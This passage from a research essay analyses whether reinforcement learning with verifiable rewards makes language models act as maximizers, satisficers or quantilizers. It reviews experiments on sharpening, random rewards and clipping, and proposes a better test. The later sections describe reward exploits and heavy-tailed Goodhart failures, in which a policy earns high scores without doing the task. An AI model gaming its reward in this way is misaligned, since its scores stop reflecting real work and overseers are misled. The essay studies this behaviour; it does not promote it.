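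The paper also reports that the 15 correct outputs had much higher perplexity under the base model than 15 incorrect outputs the base model had written itself. Relocation would produce this difference, and Yue and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary RLVR models. But a model's own samples normally have low perplexity under that model, especially at the temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 used here. MaxRL also made responses longer and kept more entropy than GRPO, so many of its outputs might have high perplexity under the base model. A better control would be the MaxRL model's outputs on problems the base model can solve. If those have equally high perplexity, the difference comes from the MaxRL model's general style and not from the three new solutions.

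The sampling settings also affect the count. If a solution needs a token that top-p sampling excludes, the base model can't produce it however many samples are drawn, even though sampling from the full distribution might eventually produce it.

### Starting from early checkpoints

The choice of starting model may matter as much as the objective. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to versions saved along the way. Reinforcement learning on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept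 rising. They conclude that the preceding fine-tuning causes the sharpening that other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning.

Thirty-two samples are too few to show that the base model rarely gave the new solutions. If a model solves a problem in 1% of samples, its pass@32 is 28%, and raising that rate to 10% raises pass@32 to 97%. The base model would have solved the same problem within a few hundred samples. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models hadn't gone through separate fine-tuning either, yet their base models had higher pass@k than the trained ones at larger k. The two findings are compatible if direct reinforcement learning raises pass@k at moderate k and lowers it at large k.

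Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. The early checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so Bansal and colleagues gave them eight worked examples in the prompt. The trained models got no examples, but they had been rewarded partly for using the right format. The results also depended on the random seed. For checkpoints before 10 billion tokens, some seeds failed, and the reported results come from the favourable ones. In one unfavourable run, the training reward was nearly identical to that of a favourable run, but pass@1 on the test hardly improved and pass@32 fell.

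On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning helped less and performed worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed this gap, while quadrupling the model's size did not. This suggests that even without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning was building on solutions the model had partly learned from text.

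Bansal and colleagues also tested whether larger groups get around the sampling obstacle. They trained on questions that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, using groups of either 5 or 64 samples per question. Both settings reached similar pass@k, but the smaller groups needed less computation. Small groups miss more successes on any one question but leave time for more questions, so they work as long as some questions are easy enough. The test doesn't cover a training set where nearly every question has a success rate of 0.1%.

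### Move probabilities in chess

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer how probability moved from success counts or from the likelihood of a few texts. Shen and colleagues avoided this by studying chess, where a position has a limited number of legal moves and a program can compute a probability for each. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces made of chess moves, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. Their base model π0 is the fine-tuned model before GRPO.

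The model writes out possible continuations before it chooses a move, so the same move can follow many different traces. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces per puzzle and averaged the move probabilities over them, which groups outputs by move regardless of wording. They then looked for the single power α that brought the fine-tuned policy closest to the trained one across all positions, measured by KL divergence. The table gives results for a 50-million-parameter model. "Share explained" is the fraction of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies that disappears when the fine-tuned policy is raised to the power α. The last two columns come from a separate linear fit between the two policies' log-probabilities, after subtracting each policy's average for the position.

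| Training step | α | Share explained | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 3% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 250 | 1.27 | 16% | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 750 | 1.35 | 17% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

Training sharpened the policy on average, but raising the old policy's probabilities to a single power explains only about a sixth of the change. R² overstates the evidence for sharpening because it measures how closely the trained policy still resembles the old one. An untrained copy would have a slope and an R² of 1, and R² fell as training went on. R² also counts every legal move equally, so errors in estimating the probabilities of very improbable moves may have lowered it.

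Much of the mismatch comes from differences between positions. When Shen and colleagues fitted a separate α for each position, the median α was 1.72, and tempering explained a median of 49% of the change. It explained at least 93% in a quarter of positions and 8% or less in another quarter.

The changes in positions that tempering didn't fit were sorted by what happened to the correct move. In "ground-truth amplification", the correct move was already among the three most likely and gained probability. In "tail discovery", it started outside the top three with a probability below 5% and moved into the top three. In "wrong-mode amplification", it stayed outside the top three while the policy's most likely wrong move gained probability. Ground-truth amplification was the most common on easy puzzles, while tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both became more common on harder ones. In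 one of the hardest puzzles, the correct move had almost no probability after pretraining and was still unlikely after fine-tuning, but it became the most likely move during reinforcement learning, while a wrong move also kept considerable probability.

The mixture explains why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. The entropy of the move distribution fell from 1.370 to 0.705, so the policy became much more concentrated even though some rare moves became more likely. The average entropy of the reasoning tokens fell only from 0.536 to 0.492.

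A move below the 5% threshold isn't necessarily very rare. A fine-tuned policy that plays a move 4% of the time would play it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, and in 128 attempts almost always. A full solution can be much rarer, though. If a puzzle requires four moves and each has a probability of 4%, the policy solves it about once in 390,000 attempts. A move can also enter the top three with only a small gain in probability, since third place in an uncertain position may require little more than 5%.

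Noise could account for some of the discoveries. With 128 traces, the standard error on a probability of 5% can be as large as 2 percentage points, so some moves that seemed to start below the threshold probably started above it. This would affect borderline cases, but would not explain a move that went from nearly absent to ranked first. Memorization is unlikely, because no test position appeared in the pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data. The policy therefore never sampled a correct answer to these puzzles during training, and must have learned to find the moves from other puzzles.

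The result also depends on using the fine-tuned policy as π0. The best power for the step from pretraining to fine-tuning was 0.57, so fine-tuning had flattened the move distribution before reinforcement learning concentrated it again. The whole process would show less sharpening if measured from the pretrained model, and fine-tuning might account for part of the increase in probability of some moves that reinforcement learning promoted.

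### Larger systems

The chess models had at most 1 billion parameters, and MaxRL's largest model had 4 billion. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at the scale of the most capable systems. Testing this would require sampling a large model before and after reinforcement learning, but companies that sell access to a finished system often don't release its base model.

A system's solution to an open mathematical problem doesn't show which stage of training made that solution more likely. Nobody had found the solution before, so it can't have been in the training data, but it may have come from pretraining, fine-tuning on expert work, reinforcement learning or a large number of attempts filtered by a verifier. Unless someone can sample the base model, its success rate on the problem could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

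## Which pattern is evidence of maximization

A maximizer always takes the best available output. A satisficer takes any output that is good enough, and a quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction q of a reference distribution, here the base model. A researcher can't recognize a maximizer just from how its KL divergence splits between sharpening and relocation, because several of these policies can produce the same split, and with 0/1 rewards some of them produce the same distribution. "Maximizer" here describes only how a policy's outputs rank by reward. A network could behave like one without computing the reward or comparing options internally.

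### What each chooser does to the base model

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer as a safer alternative to the maximizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a maximizer that trades on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected utility and draws one from the top fraction q, say 10%, weighted by how likely the person is to take it, so bizarre actions stay fairly rare. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, which here is the person's. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, for any measure of harm that can't be negative.

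*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a language model could serve as the reference distribution. It notes that a quantilizer with q = 0 is a maximizer, and that a simple way to quantilize is to draw many samples and keep the best, which is best-of-n sampling.

To compare the choosers, suppose the base model gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A program scores them 3, 8, 10 and 1 respectively, and a score of 8 is good enough. A satisficer can behave in at least two ways. A "sampling satisficer" draws B or C in proportion to their base-model probabilities, and a "repeating satisficer" always gives B, the more likely of the two. In the table, y* is the best output and all figures are in nats.

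| Chooser | KL in general | Cross-entropy here | Entropy here | KL here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1.142 | 1.142 | 0 |
| Maximizer (always C) | −ln π0(y*) | 1.897 | 0 | 1.897 |
| Best-of-4 | At most ln n − (n−1)/n | 1.489 | 0.935 | 0.554 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.45 | ln(1/q) | 1.435 | 0.637 | 0.799 |
| Sampling satisficer | −ln of the base probability of all acceptable outputs | 1.435 | 0.637 | 0.799 |
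| Repeating satisficer (always B) | −ln of the base probability of the likeliest acceptable output | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

The maximizer and the repeating satisficer both have zero entropy, so a complete collapse onto one output isn't enough to distinguish them. Their cross-entropies differ only because the best answer is rarer than the most likely acceptable one. If B had the top score, the two policies would be identical. The quantilizer and the sampling satisficer are identical because exactly 45% of the base model's outputs are acceptable. A quantilizer with a q of 0.15 or less always gives C, so it is indistinguishable from the maximizer.

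Some policies match none of these patterns exactly. A quantilizer and a sampling satisficer both multiply the probability of every output they keep by the same factor, 1/q. He et al. found that GRPO raised the probability of a prover's common correct proofs but almost never raised that of the rarest ones, so the prover was neither. It was closer to a repeating satisficer, though it had not collapsed onto one proof.

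*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

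With a verifier, the formula can be far off even for long texts, because all correct outputs tie for first place. If the program breaks ties at random, best-of-n raises the success rate to pass@n and leaves the proportions among correct outputs unchanged. Its divergence is then KL(pass@n || ρ0), which never exceeds −ln ρ0. For a base success rate of 20% and n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, but the true value is 1.61. Best-of-64 then almost exactly matches the base model conditioned on being correct, which is the same distribution a program would produce by accepting the first correct output it finds.

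Even with a graded reward, best-of-n and the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning can give the same output distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) constructs such a reward. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of base outputs that score below it. The optimum for a penalty of strength β multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so a reward of r = (n − 1)β ln u gives the same result. The match is exact when scores vary continuously, but fails for a finite set of equally likely outputs.

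### Optimization power and its ceiling

The split leaves out how good an output is, which the measure proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* takes into account. With the base model as the unoptimized process, the optimization power of an output y, in bits, is

power(y) = −log₂ [probability that a base output scores at least as high as y]

One bit is 0.69 nats. In the four-answer example, no other answer scores as high as C, so C's power is −log₂ 0.15 = 2.74 bits. Only B and C score at least as high as B, so B's power is −log₂ 0.45 = 1.15 bits.

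If a verifier replaces the graded score and accepts both B and C as correct, the two are equally good and each has a power of 1.15 bits. The table gives the average power of three policies under each kind of reward.

| Policy | Graded score | 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer (always C) | 2.74 | 1.15 |
| Sampling satisficer (B or C) | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| Repeating satisficer (always B) | 1.15 | 1.15 |

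Under a 0/1 reward, every correct output has a power of −log₂ ρ0, where ρ0 is the base model's success rate, and no output can have more. This maximum is 2.3 bits for a problem the base model solves 20% of the time and 10.0 bits for one it solves 0.1% of the time. A policy reaches it by being correct every time, whichever correct outputs it gives, so RLVR scores can't distinguish the "best" output from one that is "good enough".

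Yudkowsky treats high optimization power as strong evidence of an optimization process. If a trained model always solves a problem that its base model solved once in 1,000 attempts, that process was training, which favoured correct answers. The model's high optimization power doesn't show what rule it follows when choosing among several correct outputs.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that an outcome's low probability without optimization isn't enough to show even that an optimizer produced it. If every known optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome with 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, although an unoptimized process would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The evidence depends on how probable the outcome is under each hypothesis. A maximizer and a satisficer would both succeed on every RLVR problem they can solve, so a success has a likelihood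 ratio of 1 and favours neither.

### The argument from likely outputs

The findings on concentration suggest an argument against maximization:

1. A maximizer takes the best output, however rare it was under the base model.
2. RLVR mostly favours outputs the base model already found likely.
3. Policies trained with RLVR therefore don't maximize.

The first premise is true of a policy that maximizes reward alone. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the whole objective will sometimes give a rare output less probability than a common one with a lower reward. The optimum of that objective is the exponential tilt, in which the odds between two outputs are their base odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). An output that is 1,000 times as rare as its rival in the base model therefore needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become equally common. With an advantage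 of 0.1, it becomes 22 times as common as its rival if β is 0.01, but only 0.15 times as common if β is 0.02. This exception doesn't apply to RLVR runs without a KL penalty.

Experiments on mathematics support the second premise well, although the chess and MaxRL results show that some rare outputs also gain probability. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the best outputs were rare. With 0/1 rewards, all correct outputs tie for best. On a problem that the base model solves 30% of the time, a maximizer can therefore repeat the most likely correct output without losing any reward, and this would look the same as a preference for likely outputs.

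The argument therefore applies only to problems where every correct output is rare, or where a graded reward scores a rare output above the common ones. On those problems, failed exploration would produce the same result. Suppose one solution has a reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 20%, and another has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1 in 100,000. If the better solution's probability doesn't change, a run that draws 16 samples on each of 10 visits to the prompt has a 0.16% chance of finding it. Even a rule that always selected the highest-scoring output sampled would almost certainly select one with a reward of 0.8.

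Evidence against maximization would be a case where training sampled the better output, rewarded it more, and still didn't make the policy prefer it. The prover experiment falls just short of this because the rare proofs were sampled and the verifier accepted them, but they received the same reward as the common proofs. Maximizing reward therefore wouldn't favor the rare proofs.

### The argument from collapse

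The same experiments also suggest an argument for maximization:

1. A maximizer with one best output gives that output every time.
2. RLVR makes policies concentrate on fewer outputs.
3. Policies trained with RLVR are therefore becoming maximizers.

The premises don't establish the conclusion, because a satisficer that repeats its choice also gives the same output every time. Yudkowsky makes the related point that saying a coin wants heads predicts nothing more than saying it always lands heads. Collapse can still be evidence of maximization if maximizers are more likely than the alternatives to cause it, but there are two reasons to doubt that they are.

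A 0/1 reward gives every correct output the same score. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time. The base model conditioned on being correct gets the full reward at a divergence of 1.61 nats. A policy that always repeats one correct text with a base probability of one in a million gets the same reward at a divergence of 13.82 nats. The additional 12.21 nats of concentration add no reward, so reward maximization can't explain them.

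Training settings can also change the amount of concentration while leaving average accuracy almost the same. GRPO's clipping rule has an upper limit, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond about 20%, and a lower limit, which stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by about 20%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the upper limit while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with real rewards, and the model's entropy stayed higher. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing it raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average single-sample accuracy went from 38.0% to 38.2%. These averages come from only three runs per setting, but they suggest that policies can get nearly the same reward with quite different coverage.

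The other reason for doubt is that collapse also occurs when the reward is random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and set each output's reward by a simulated coin flip, so every output had the same expected reward of one half. The policy's entropy still fell steadily with clipping, though it rose without it.

Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and they attribute the drop to clipping. At most positions in a text, one token has nearly all the probability. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter model gave a single token at least 90% at 78% of positions in a test on school mathematics problems. A token at 95% can grow by at most about 5%, so it never reaches the upper clipping limit. A token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, and any further reward in that batch has no effect.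 Clipping therefore limits the gains that rare tokens make from random rewards, but not the gains of common ones. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it limits the random penalties on rare tokens, but when the two limits are equal, the upper one has more influence.

Two controls support this explanation. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, whose token probabilities were nearly uniform, clipping left entropy roughly constant. They also copied a model partway through training with real rewards, gave each copy the same next batch, and changed only the clipping limits. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy and adding the lower limit raised it, with or without the other limit.

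Real rewards do contribute to the collapse. With no upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. The loss of entropy in an ordinary RLVR run therefore has more than one cause, and to isolate the reward's contribution, a researcher has to subtract the change in entropy under a random reward with the same settings. Sampling noise can add to the loss even without clipping, as Huang and colleagues showed for a reward that is the same for every output.

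### Higher accuracy from random rewards

A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that a policy was pursuing correct answers, because random rewards can raise accuracy as well as reduce variety. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

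Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve accuracy. One explanation is that clipping amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of them. Chen and colleagues argue against the clipping explanation because clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often improved more without it. They propose that strong models benefit because most of their outputs are correct, so a random reward less often reinforces a mistake.

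That account also predicts failures. When Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on harder problems from past AIME exams, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They warn that a policy with most of its probability on wrong answers may become more concentrated on them. A low-entropy policy can therefore be confidently wrong, which would not result from maximizing correctness.

Mao and colleagues found that the starting model matters even when the outputs and rewards are the same. They generated answers with a version of OLMo-2 saved at the end of pretraining, assigned random rewards, and trained both that version and a slightly later one on the same data. Over 16 runs each, accuracy on synthetic mathematics problems rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 points for the later one. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

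Random rewards carry no information about which answers were correct, so the model's accuracy must have come from abilities it already had or from information in the prompts. In a further test that supports this, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and trained a later OLMo-2 version with an initial accuracy of 20.5%. The best run reached 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but accuracy never exceeded 23% when they removed it. The best runs exaggerate the usual effect, because picking the best of 16 runs, or of 32 in the random-token test, is itself best-of-n selection. They still show that success rate can rise substantially without a reward for success.

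### Rare outputs and extreme rewards

If concentration is weak evidence of maximization, relocation is not necessarily stronger evidence. A maximizer would produce a rare output if it scored highest, but imitation can also make rare outputs common. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on notes in one author's private shorthand. The trained model will often write such notes, which the base model would hardly ever have written, even though nobody scored any output.

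Imitation is more effective than reinforcement learning at relocating probability to outputs the base model rarely produces. If each output y has its own logit, one step of fine-tuning on y raises that logit in proportion to 1 − π(y). Reinforcement learning raises it in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − ρ), where r(y) is the output's reward and ρ is the average reward. The factor π(y) appears because training must sample the output before it can reward it. If a prompt has only one correct output, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, imitation raises its logit about a million times as much. A researcher who finds relocation therefore has to rule out demonstrations before attributing it to a reward.

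A small divergence isn't evidence against maximization either. Developers often penalize KL divergence, hoping that a policy close to its base can't exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Policies can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

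The proof moves a little probability onto outputs with extreme rewards. If outputs with a reward of at least t get a total probability of 10/t, they add at least 10 to the average reward. How far this moves the model from its base model depends on how rare those outputs were under the base model. The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t², with a light-tailed one, where it is e^(−t).

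| Minimum reward t of the favoured outputs | Their probability after training | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach the same average score with less divergence from the base model by favouring more extreme outputs, and the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as those outputs become more extreme. Almost all of the policy's outputs are still the base model's usual ones. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy need not be any more useful than the base model, however high its average score.

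Satisficing doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a sampling satisficer, which draws at random from all outputs with a reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in true value, because nearly every output above a very high threshold got there through error.

These results don't apply to a 0/1 reward, which has no tail, and they may not apply to current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two such models gave to random token sequences and to text from a Llama chat model, and the distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with high rewards. Outputting the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that future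 rewards could have heavier tails, and that even where the low-divergence policies exist, training may not find them.

If a reward exploit, an output that earns a reward without doing the task, went from rare to common, that would be stronger evidence of maximization than ordinary relocation. A correct solution could become common because the model imitated one or learned a general skill, but when a task has no demonstrations of the exploit, little besides the reward would explain its spread. *Checking the Checkers* reports that whether training finds such an error depends on the policy's existing tendencies, since a model can't learn from an output it never produces. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

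To measure an exploit's rise, a researcher would need its frequency before and after training. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 base outputs takes about 30,000 samples to detect with 95% probability. If training raised its frequency to 90%, the divergence would be at least 8.0 nats. With a 0/1 reward, even that rise wouldn't distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer, because the exploit would be the most likely acceptable output if honest successes were rarer still. The rise would be evidence of maximization if the exploit earned a higher reward than an honest solution that the base model often gives, and displaced that solution.

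### A better test

That last condition suggests a more informative experiment, in which the reward is graded so that some correct answers score higher than others. For example, a program could give higher scores to shorter valid proofs or to faster correct code. The score should have an upper limit, so that a few extreme values can't dominate the average.

The prompts should have a best output that is uncommon under the base model but not too rare to sample. If its probability is 2%, a group of 16 samples contains it about 28% of the time, and 160 samples contain it at least once about 96% of the time. If the policy still doesn't come to prefer that output, failed exploration is unlikely to be the reason. The prompts should also have a merely acceptable output that the base model gives much more often, perhaps 40% of the time.

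If training stops too early, a process that would eventually maximize will look like a repeating satisficer, because the common output starts with much more probability than the best one. Suppose the common output has probability 0.40 and reward 0.8, the best has probability 0.02 and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The average reward is initially 0.34. Under plain gradient ascent with separate logits, the gradient on the common output's logit is proportional to 0.40 × (0.8 − 0.34) and the gradient on the best output's logit is proportional to 0.02 × (1 − 0.34), so the first is about 14 times as large. Once the wrong outputs have nearly disappeared, the average approaches 0.8 and only the best output's logit still has a positive gradient.

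After training, the researcher draws a large sample of outputs from the base model for each prompt, scores them, and finds where the trained policy's outputs rank among them. The researcher should also train copies of the same base model on a reward that swaps the scores of the best output and another acceptable one. A maximizer would shift toward the new best output, while a policy that settles for any acceptable output would not, because both outputs are still acceptable.

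| Chooser | Rank of its outputs among base samples | Effect of exchanging the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | At the top on every prompt | It switches to the new best output |
| Best-of-n | On average, about 1 in n + 1 base outputs score higher | It gives the new best output more often than before |
| Quantilizer | Spread over the top fraction q on every prompt | None, if both outputs are in that fraction |
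| Sampling satisficer | Spread over all acceptable outputs | None |
| Repeating satisficer | At one acceptable rank, not necessarily the top | None |

Using many prompts also distinguishes the quantilizer from the sampling satisficer, although the two can be identical on a single prompt. If 45% of the base model's outputs are acceptable on one prompt and 2% on another, the satisficer samples from the top 45% on the first and the top 2% on the second, while a quantilizer samples from the same top fraction on both. The best-of-n entry agrees with Beirami and colleagues' bound, which is that best-of-n beats the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

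The number of base samples limits the resolution of a rank. If a trained output scores higher than all of 1,000 base samples, the researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 330 base outputs would do as well, which is a power of at least 8.4 bits. The researcher would need more samples to tell a policy at the top 0.1% from one at the top 0.001%.

Another copy should be trained with random rewards and the same clipping, group size and number of updates. Any concentration in this copy doesn't depend on which outputs are better. If the scored copies collapse onto the same common output before and after the exchange, their collapse probably has the same cause as the concentration in the random-reward copy. If they collapse onto whichever output scores higher, the reward determines where the probability goes.

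Even then, the experiment would show that training selects high-scoring outputs, not that the trained policy compares scores when it answers. Describing a new scoring rule in the prompt, without further training, would partly test whether it does. A policy that maximizes whatever score is described in the prompt should change its choice, while one that has only learned which outputs scored well during training may not. If the choice stayed the same, the result would be ambiguous, because the policy might misunderstand the rule or still be maximizing the old score.

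A satisficer with a very high threshold would also pass most of these checks. In the four-answer example, a threshold of 9 leaves C as the only acceptable answer. The prompts should therefore allow outputs that score just below the best. The researcher can then fit each chooser's q or threshold on half of the prompts and compare how well the choosers predict the outputs on the other half. This comparison gives the likelihood ratio that a success score under a 0/1 reward can't provide. It also follows Yudkowsky's condition that an inferred preference should improve later predictions by enough to justify assuming it.
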